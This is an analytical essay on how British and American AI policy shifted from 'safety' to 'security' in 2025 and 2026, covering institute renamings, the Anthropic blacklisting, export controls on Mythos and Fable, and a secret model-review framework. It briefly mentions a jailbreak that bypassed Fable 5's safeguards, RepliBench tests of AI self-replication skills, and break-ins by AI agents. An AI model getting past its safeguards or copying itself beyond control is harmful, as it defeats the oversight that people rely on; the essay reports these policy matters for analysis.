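The European Union and nine countries, including Britain and the United States, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) was about AI safety throughout, and the members hoped that trustworthy AI would benefit "all of humanity". Their four priorities were research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at every level of development.

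In December 2025 the members also renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The ten members stayed the same. Britain, which had put "security" in the name of its own institute, became the coordinator of a network with neither "safety" nor "security" in its name. Every member could accept the word "measurement", whatever it thought of safety, though nobody involved gave this as the reason for the choice.

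Several countries still use "safety" in their institutes' names. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's meeting in Seoul that year, lists contributions from the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain dropped the name.

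The French member is usually known in English as the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, but its French name uses *sécurité*, the same word the Canadian institute's French name uses for "safety". As with the Chinese word *anquan*, the choice between "safety" and "security" in English partly depends on the translator, so counting the French institute as evidence of securitization would mean relying on a translation.

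### What the institutes did next

In March 2025, soon after renaming its institute, the UK government opened a £5 million research fund, the first under the new name, and described the fund's subjects as critical to national security. But those subjects included protecting critical systems from failure, which engineers would normally call safety.

The institute also continued to study loss of control. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself to other computers. In May it published a research agenda that, according to the technology trade association techUK (2025), covered the autonomous behaviour of models, widespread disruption of society and the manipulation of human opinions. In July the institute and its partners, including Canada's AI Safety Institute, launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. These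 choices suggest that Kyle's new name for the institute was not an instruction to concentrate on criminals and foreign enemies.

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute still described its aim as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". Its featured work included a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people and a comparison of the hacking abilities of open and closed models. Two recent open models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison is the kind of work Kyle had asked for, while the persuasion study is closer to the institute's original remit.

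In October 2026 the government also promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government justified the wider package by citing cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats, so security arguments may have helped win funding for alignment research.

The institute did move closer to the centre of government in September 2026, when its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Paris School scholars would probably find this appointment more revealing than the institute's name.

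At first, the American centre also did what its new mandate described. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which found that they performed worse than leading American models and were easier for attackers to hijack. In 2026 the centre became much less open. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, wrote that the administration had told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In November an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), confirmed that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

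The centre was also short of leaders and money. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more attention and funding.

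By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind and ordered federal agencies to do the same, so the new name is not necessarily a dramatic claim about the technology. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) described NASA hurrying to change its communications and digital systems. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new title by the end of September 2026, but it keeps its original publication date. It still links to the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, whose name has not changed.

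The centre has continued testing. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the questions concern knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses, and that Scale tried them on roughly 30 frontier models. The models answered correctly about half the time, and the best model about 67% of the time. Even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous, they usually answered it. Scale and the government announced their partnership in February 2025, so it has continued under all three of the centre's names.

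There is little public evidence that the American centre continued to work on alignment or loss of control. It no longer publishes, so the work may have stopped or may have continued out of public view.

### Did the renamings securitize anything?

None of the renamings meets the Copenhagen School's definition of securitization.

| Renaming | Existential threat claimed? | Speaker and audience | Secrecy or extraordinary measures |
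|---|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2025 | No, though Kyle mentioned threats to democracy | Kyle, to the Munich conference and then Parliament | None |
| US, June 2025 | No, only risks to national security | Lutnick, mainly to the AI industry | None at first, but public reports stopped a year later |
| International network, December 2025 | No | Member governments, to AI researchers and evaluators | None, and members published joint guidance |
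| US, autumn 2026 | No | Trump, to federal agencies | None resulting from the name, since reports had already stopped |

Kyle came closest to securitizing AI. In the announcement he spoke of people who would use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". Since the survival of a political system can be a referent object, a generous reader could call this a securitizing move. But in Munich Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", and most of his argument was about growth. He promised higher wages, which is unusual in a speech seeking emergency powers, and presented security as a way to win public confidence in AI so that more people would use it.

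Kyle also did not need to persuade anyone. A minister can rename part of a department without a vote, and Kyle gave Parliament his written statement ten days after the announcement. His audience could have disliked the name, but they had no exceptional measure to accept or reject.

The American case is harder to judge because secrecy did follow, but it came a year after the first renaming and about two months after Anthropic announced a model with exceptional hacking ability. That timing suggests that the model, or the alarm about it, mattered more than the centre's name. The comparison with Britain suggests the same, since anyone who used the names to predict which government would become more secretive would have been wrong. The British institute, which has "security" in its name, still publishes its research, and in November 2026 its directors released an open letter, *Letter to Prime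 Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The American centre, which has neither "safety" nor "security" in its name, has gone quiet.

Congress has treated the American centre as a subject for ordinary politics. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In August members of Congress began to ask why the centre's reports had stopped. The word "safety" has also returned. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The members mentioned the break-ins by AI agents and listed loss of control alongside threats to national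 security.

### Why the governments changed the names

The British renaming looks most like a change of label to suit the new American administration. A few days before Kyle's speech, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). Britain then joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration, citing concerns about global governance and national security (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) presented the renaming as part of an effort to align British policy with America's.

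This evidence is circumstantial, because it rests mainly on timing. But Britain had good reason to avoid quarrelling over a word. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. Most of those companies are American. The explanation also fits what happened afterwards, since the institute continued nearly all of its research. Kyle had promised on the day that its work "won't change".

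A real shift towards national security explains less of the British renaming. The criminal misuse team was new, but it dealt with fraud and child abuse, which are matters for the police more than the armed forces. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. He had an interest in playing down the change, but the institute's earlier tests for weapons and hacking risks support his claim.

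In the United States, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also saw the renaming as a change of label. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The institute's survival had not been guaranteed, because President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term. Carvao disagreed with the label explanation in a second article, a month after the renaming. He saw a shift from reducing long-term risks towards innovation, speed and global competition.

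Carvao has the better argument about the centre's purpose, and MacKenzie about its daily work. The centre kept testing for weapons risks, but Lutnick added the job of opposing foreign regulation and removed the general concern with safety. Deregulation therefore explains the American renaming better than the British one. The renaming repealed no rules, because the institute had never made binding ones, but companies and foreign governments could see from it what the administration thought of such rules.

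### Does the change of words lower the standard?

The shift from safety to security in American policy extends beyond the renaming of one small centre. Executive Order 14409 gives security agencies the lead in testing frontier models. The Congressional Research Service, which provides Congress with nonpartisan analysis, wrote in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) that the order continued "an apparent shift in focus" from AI safety under Biden's revoked order to AI security.

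For the Service, safety included making AI systems conform to human values, and security included protecting those systems from cyberattacks. Kyle instead used "security" to mean protecting the public from people who attack them with AI. Neither meaning requires a claim about survival, so a government could become much more interested in AI security, in either sense, without securitizing AI.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, think that security arguments have made AI less safe. Their paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) depends on the concept of a *risk threshold*, the level of risk above which somebody has to act. They take their model from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the analysis of nuclear risks. Starr thought that experts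 should estimate a risk and that society should decide, through its democratic institutions, whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year for every million people.

No government has agreed on such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have filled the gap with their own standards, which they justify by an arms race with China and by speculative "existential" risks. If losing the race would be a catastrophe, almost any fault in an American system looks tolerable. The armed forces then adopt models that would fail the tests they apply to other equipment. Those models may harm civilians and give adversaries new weaknesses to attack, which would damage the national security the policy is meant to protect.

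The two researchers also object to how the meaning of "safety" has changed. In engineering, a system is safe if it is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a particular use. Aviation regulators, for example, certify an aircraft design against specific requirements. AI developers more often ask whether a model has dangerous abilities or follows its developers' intentions. A model could do well on both tests and still be far too unreliable to help choose military targets. Khlaaf and Myers West think this looser meaning made it easier for Vance to mock safety in a speech that also praised "reliable power plants", which depend on safety engineering.

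They include Britain's institute among the bodies that rely too much on testing general abilities. But the institute already used that method when it had "safety" in its name, so on their account the renaming changed little. No one can show that either renaming lowered a threshold, because neither institute had published a numerical limit on acceptable harm. Lutnick's focus on "demonstrable risks" is better evidence for their view, since it narrowed the dangers the American centre had to consider. The end of the centre's public reports is also relevant, because outsiders can no longer see how much risk officials are willing to accept.

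Their argument is weaker where they treat danger from an AI system's own behaviour as speculation. That was easier to defend in 2025 than after the break-ins of 2026. They also group together people who draw opposite conclusions from the fear of extinction. Aschenbrenner uses it partly to argue for an American lead, which could excuse taking a lot of risk, whereas Futerman uses it to argue that governments should hold back.

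Security claims can also make a government stricter, as it was about foreigners' use of the technology in its June 2026 order to Anthropic. That same month, President Trump told the national security agencies to speed up their own use of frontier models, but required the systems to be reliable and controllable. Khlaaf and Myers West's warning applies mainly to this push for faster use, and whether it proves right will depend on how strictly the agencies enforce those requirements.

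## Emergency powers and secrecy in US policy on frontier AI, 2025 and 2026

While the American institute lost its directors and stopped publishing, other parts of the federal government used much stronger powers over AI. Between November 2025 and August 2026, President Trump and his officials launched a research programme they compared to the Manhattan Project, tried to blacklist a leading AI company, forced that company to withdraw its best models, and completed a review system for new models without publishing its rules.

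### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Commission had asked Congress for a Manhattan Project to build AGI a year earlier, but the order had little in common with that proposal apart from the historical comparison.

The order required the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single platform. Researchers would use it to train AI models for science and have AI agents run experiments. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them. AGI was not among the goals. The order provided no new money, which only Congress could supply,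 and gave nobody emergency powers over companies or chips.

The Genesis Mission is weak evidence that AI has been securitized. Trump described a race for technological dominance, but he asked his audience only to accept that government laboratories should do more of their usual work with better tools.

### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

The first real use of security powers against an AI company began as a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use any model it bought "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and refused to sign without them. In February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's models, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (2026). In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which required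 the armed forces to stop using its models and barred defence contractors from using them in government work. The label is designed for suppliers through which an adversary might spy on or sabotage American systems.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic accept his terms. The Institute for Law & AI called this an enormous escalation. President Biden had used the Act only to collect information from AI companies, whereas Hegseth was probably referring to the part that can force companies to accept government contracts.

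Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, because he could compel Anthropic to supply its models only if national defence needed them, and could ban them only if they endangered it. Officials may have had a theory that covered both, but they seem more likely to have been looking for whichever security power would help them win the argument.

Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to the claim in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, saying that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to mobilize the country's resources in emergencies. Anthropic sued over the supply chain label, which a judge had ruled illegal by 19 September, according to *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026).

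### Mythos and a nearly abandoned order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected partners, through its Project Glasswing programme. OpenAI soon previewed GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with similar abilities, in much the same way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of financial companies. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded from these events that AI companies, rather than the government, were driving the national debate on AI and cybersecurity.

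Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models as the government licenses medicines. Other officials and much of the industry objected, and the White House settled on a draft order that would let companies volunteer their models for review before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Trump was to sign the order on 21 May in front of the leaders of the main AI companies, but that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying in. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had telephoned that morning to warn that a voluntary system might turn into licensing and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

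So the threat from China, which Aschenbrenner and the Commission had cited to argue for more state involvement, here helped to stop a fairly mild form of it. Others in Trump's movement wanted the government to go further, and a few days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to make testing of advanced models compulsory.

On 26 May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a settled procedure, a White House under pressure would improvise the government's response to the next AI threat. They called this a recipe for overreach.

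### Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The main change from the leaked draft was that companies would give the government access for up to 30 days instead of 90. Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own defences. Agencies have to protect their networks, and the Treasury sets up a clearinghouse where officials and companies can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

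Section 3 deals with frontier models, in three parts:

- Agencies develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
- Developers may ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners.
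- Nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

CSIS thought the order would change little, because the biggest developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's centre test their models for national security risks. But the centre is a civilian body, and the order put the NSA, an intelligence agency, in charge of deciding which models count as dangerous. This arrangement closely fits what Hansen and Nissenbaum call technification, and the public also cannot see the test. The government has a reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to do badly on them, but it has less reason to hide the threshold.

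Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it told security agencies to adopt frontier models faster and instructed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to work with companies on the security of data centres and advanced AI. This work could include joint testing and technical support. NSPM-11 offers some of the protection from spies that Aschenbrenner wanted, while leaving the companies in charge. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House stressed a chain of command from the American people through the elected president to the soldier. This is a more general form of the Pentagon's argument against Anthropic, because a supplier that forbids certain uses puts its own judgment into that chain.

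### The June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos for general use, with safeguards meant to prevent users from accessing its hacking abilities.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it had to switch both models off for everybody, and it did so that night. Its weaker models stayed available.

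Anthropic complained that the letter did not specify the danger. Officials had told the company that somebody had found a *jailbreak* for Fable 5, a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique worked in only one narrow case and could draw similar abilities out of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

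Amodei had also resisted an informal approach. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily. That request probably came before the letter, which would mean that officials resorted to compulsion only after persuasion failed.

The government began to ease the controls within two weeks. In late June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick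 kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

The export order formally restricted only foreigners, but for 18 days it also cut off Americans' access to the models. People using Mythos to find and repair software flaws were among those who lost access. The order also could do little about the same abilities elsewhere. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that experts soon realized that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar models or would have them soon.

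### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, with the controls on Anthropic still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said publicly that officials had asked for the limited release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this bad news, since the company had planned an ordinary public launch, and said the process was not quite what OpenAI thought optimal. Axios reported at the time that the administration had cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

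No law or published rule required OpenAI to wait. But the government had just shut down a competitor's best product, so OpenAI had reason to fear that refusing the request could lead to an order. The Center for American Progress calls the export controls an implicit threat to every future frontier model. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it had already restricted GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. Nobody outside the company can tell how much fear of an order affected its decision.

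In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump's June order required, and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what was in it. By mid-October Conner was still asking which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which relies on such sharing.

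Frazier and Rozenshtein had supported voluntary review while admitting that it had drawbacks. A secret benchmark lets officials favor some companies over others, because a bank or a software company outside the group of trusted partners will be less prepared for new attacks. They also note that companies recently released six models in three months, enough to strain any office that has to examine each one. The Congressional Research Service adds that if the government collects sensitive details about every frontier model, its own computers become a more attractive target for theft.

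### Trump says existing powers are enough

On 12 September Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. Trump replied two days later that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* reports that he said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies and cited its treatment of Anthropic as proof. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) reports that he thought only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Vice President Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt a bit like a Trojan horse. On 19 September Trump promised to create an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force, to watch for bad behaviour, which he said the existing courts could deal with. He also ruled out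 hindering the industry's growth in any way.

The powers he had in mind included the Defense Production Act, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026), which also cites experts' warning that nobody has tested such laws on frontier models. The Act is also better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. The president can use it to impose contracts on companies or to offer them financial incentives to expand production (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Trump's next prominent use of the Act, in October, was to raise output of petrol and diesel (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). To halt a dangerous training run, a president would have to argue that national defence needed the computing power for something else.

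Congress also has to keep renewing the Act. In December 2025 it moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). When Trump cited the Act in September 2026, it was due to expire in December. The new date probably came from the stopgap law he had signed on 2 September, which GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* describes as funding the government until 11 December. The broadest emergency power that Trump claimed over AI thus depends on a regular vote in Congress, which keeps it close to ordinary politics.

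### How well the record fits the theory

US policy fits securitization theory least well on the claim of a threat to survival. In Executive Order 14409 Trump wrote only that advanced AI introduced "new national security considerations", and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic was vaguer still. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, but only on 30 June, the day the controls ended. By September Trump was calling fears about AI safety a hoax, as TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* reported. He did speak of an enemy in October, but he meant anyone who said "artificial intelligence" instead of his preferred "super intelligence", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*.

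The most effective warnings came from Anthropic, which had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. After the June order, Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if a company describes its product as a munition often enough, "eventually a government takes you at your word". In securitization theory's terms, Anthropic made something close to a securitizing move and then lost control of the measures that followed. It had wanted early access for selected partners and had not asked for a ban on foreigners.

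It is also unclear who the audience was. In May the people whose agreement mattered were technology executives and their allies in the White House, and they refused even a voluntary review until Trump had weakened it. In June the Commerce Department needed little agreement from anyone, because Congress had given it its powers years earlier. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022. American export law has also long treated the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and it exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies. The Pentagon, by contrast, needed a court to accept its label for Anthropic, and by September a judge had refused.

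Secrecy fits securitization theory best. The benchmark is classified, the June letter left out the government's reasons, and officials still had not published the framework months after completing it. Some of this is ordinary caution, because a detailed description of a jailbreak would help attackers. But that does not explain withholding a general rule about which models the government reviews and for how long.

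The Center for American Progress sees a stark contradiction between the disclaimer of 2 June and the controls of 12 June. There is a political contradiction but probably not a legal one, because Trump's disclaimer covers only what Section 3 of the order authorizes, and Section 5 leaves every department's existing powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, but stretched it considerably by applying it to a commercial product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people could use.

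The government reversed the June controls quickly but incompletely. It lifted them through a private agreement that restored users' access to the models but set no public rule and left Lutnick free to reimpose the controls. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 before it had lifted the controls on Anthropic.

The record fits the Paris School somewhat better than the Copenhagen School. The important decisions came from an export office, an intelligence agency's tests and a procurement dispute, without a speech asking the nation to accept exceptional measures. But Bigo's examples build up slowly through daily routine, while these events took a few months and surprised nearly everyone.

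### Securitization, dual-use control or a feud

Routine export control could also explain many of the same facts. Governments have for decades controlled the export of *dual-use* technologies, such as lasers and sensors, which have civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service compares the review in Trump's June order to the controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than 40 countries on such exports. On this reading, Mythos was another dual-use technology to control. Sobhan reports that the administration was worried about misuse by military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere, which export controls are meant to prevent. Lutnick's conditions also look like the promises that exporters of sensitive goods usually make.

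However, the June letter named one company's models, whereas dual-use lists are public and cover a type of technology, so every company selling it faces the same rule. If Anthropic was right that the same jailbreak worked on GPT-5.5, a normal dual-use control would have covered that model too. The policy also treated foreign countries inconsistently. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, pointed out that the administration favoured selling advanced chips to China while barring Britain from the best American models. Girnus recalled that Washington had tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and had largely failed.

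A third reading is that the administration was punishing Anthropic, a company it disliked. The two had been in open conflict since February, and Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had publicly attacked the company. Ball could not tell whether the June order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". In September Trump boasted that he had stopped Amodei from doing bad things and mocked him for pretending to be an angel.

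The feud explains the supply chain label very well. Anthropic had refused a contract term, and no new capability or attack had made its models more dangerous to the armed forces that week. The feud explains the June controls less well, because there was a reported flaw in the safeguards and senior officials had been worried about Mythos since April. GPT-5.6 is the hardest case to explain this way, because the government delayed it too, even though OpenAI had signed its own contract with the Pentagon. The feud may still explain why OpenAI got a request while Anthropic got a ban on a Friday evening.

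The three readings are compatible. Security law gives officials wide discretion and lets them withhold their reasons, so a sincere official and a vindictive one can issue the same letter. Judging the motive behind this letter would require the government's evidence about the jailbreak and its assessment of GPT-5.5, but the administration has published neither. Conner proposes disclosure and court review to address this gap.

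### Leicht's forecast after a year and a half

In March 2025 Leicht doubted that security agencies would inevitably take over AI. He was right about research, which private investors still fund and private companies still direct. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its May funding round and roughly $1 trillion on the day Fable returned, so 18 days of emergency controls did not drive investors away, although a longer ban might have.

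Leicht had also expected the technology investors in Trump's coalition to resist state control. In May they did, and a telephone call was enough to stop the order. In June this barrier failed, probably because the two measures became public in different ways. A signing ceremony with invited executives gives opponents time to object, whereas an export letter takes effect on arrival. Leicht's barriers seem to work against policies that need money, legislation or a long public process, but to be much weaker against powers that officials already hold.

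On his own scale, decisions about AI have moved some distance towards the national security world. The NSA decides which models are covered, and companies wait for approval before releasing them. He had mostly discussed whether the state would take over development, but the state found it easier to take control of release. It is still unclear whether securitization will be irreversible, as he feared. The controls ended in less than three weeks, but the review system they helped to enforce has continued.

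### Secrecy without a national project

Futerman and other critics of a national AGI project argued that a claim about survival would lead to such a project, which would then lead to secrecy and a reckless race. In 2026, secrecy and emergency controls came without a national project. This fits poorly with the critics' argument, which treats the project as the main cause of secrecy. It also means that avoiding a national project was not enough to keep AI policy in the open.

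The controls also slowed AI down, although critics had feared that security officials would push it forward and treat safety tests as delay. The officials took two models off the market over a flaw in their safeguards and held back a third. Ball suggested that people who fear extinction, perhaps including some of Anthropic's own staff, might welcome the order for that reason. The case is at least a counterexample to the idea that national security framing always favours haste.

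But the government mostly slowed the release of models, not their development. Anthropic could keep training its next model while Fable was offline. The ban on foreign employees would have hurt its research if it had lasted, and the critic Gary Marcus thought it might send Chinese-born researchers home, but this was a side effect. A company that has to wait for approval may use its best model internally for longer. *Training AGI in Secret* warned about this period, when only a few people can check a powerful system. Government testers are now among those people, which is an improvement, but outside researchers have to wait longer, and the test results may stay classified.

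The critics' claim about restraint, that a government racing a rival would refuse to consider a pause, proved more accurate. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American companies asked for slower development, and Altman offered the administration a role in coordinating it internationally. Trump refused because the United States was ahead of China and he intended to keep it there. Within the same year, the rivalry with China had been used to justify both delaying models that foreigners might misuse and refusing to slow development of more powerful ones.
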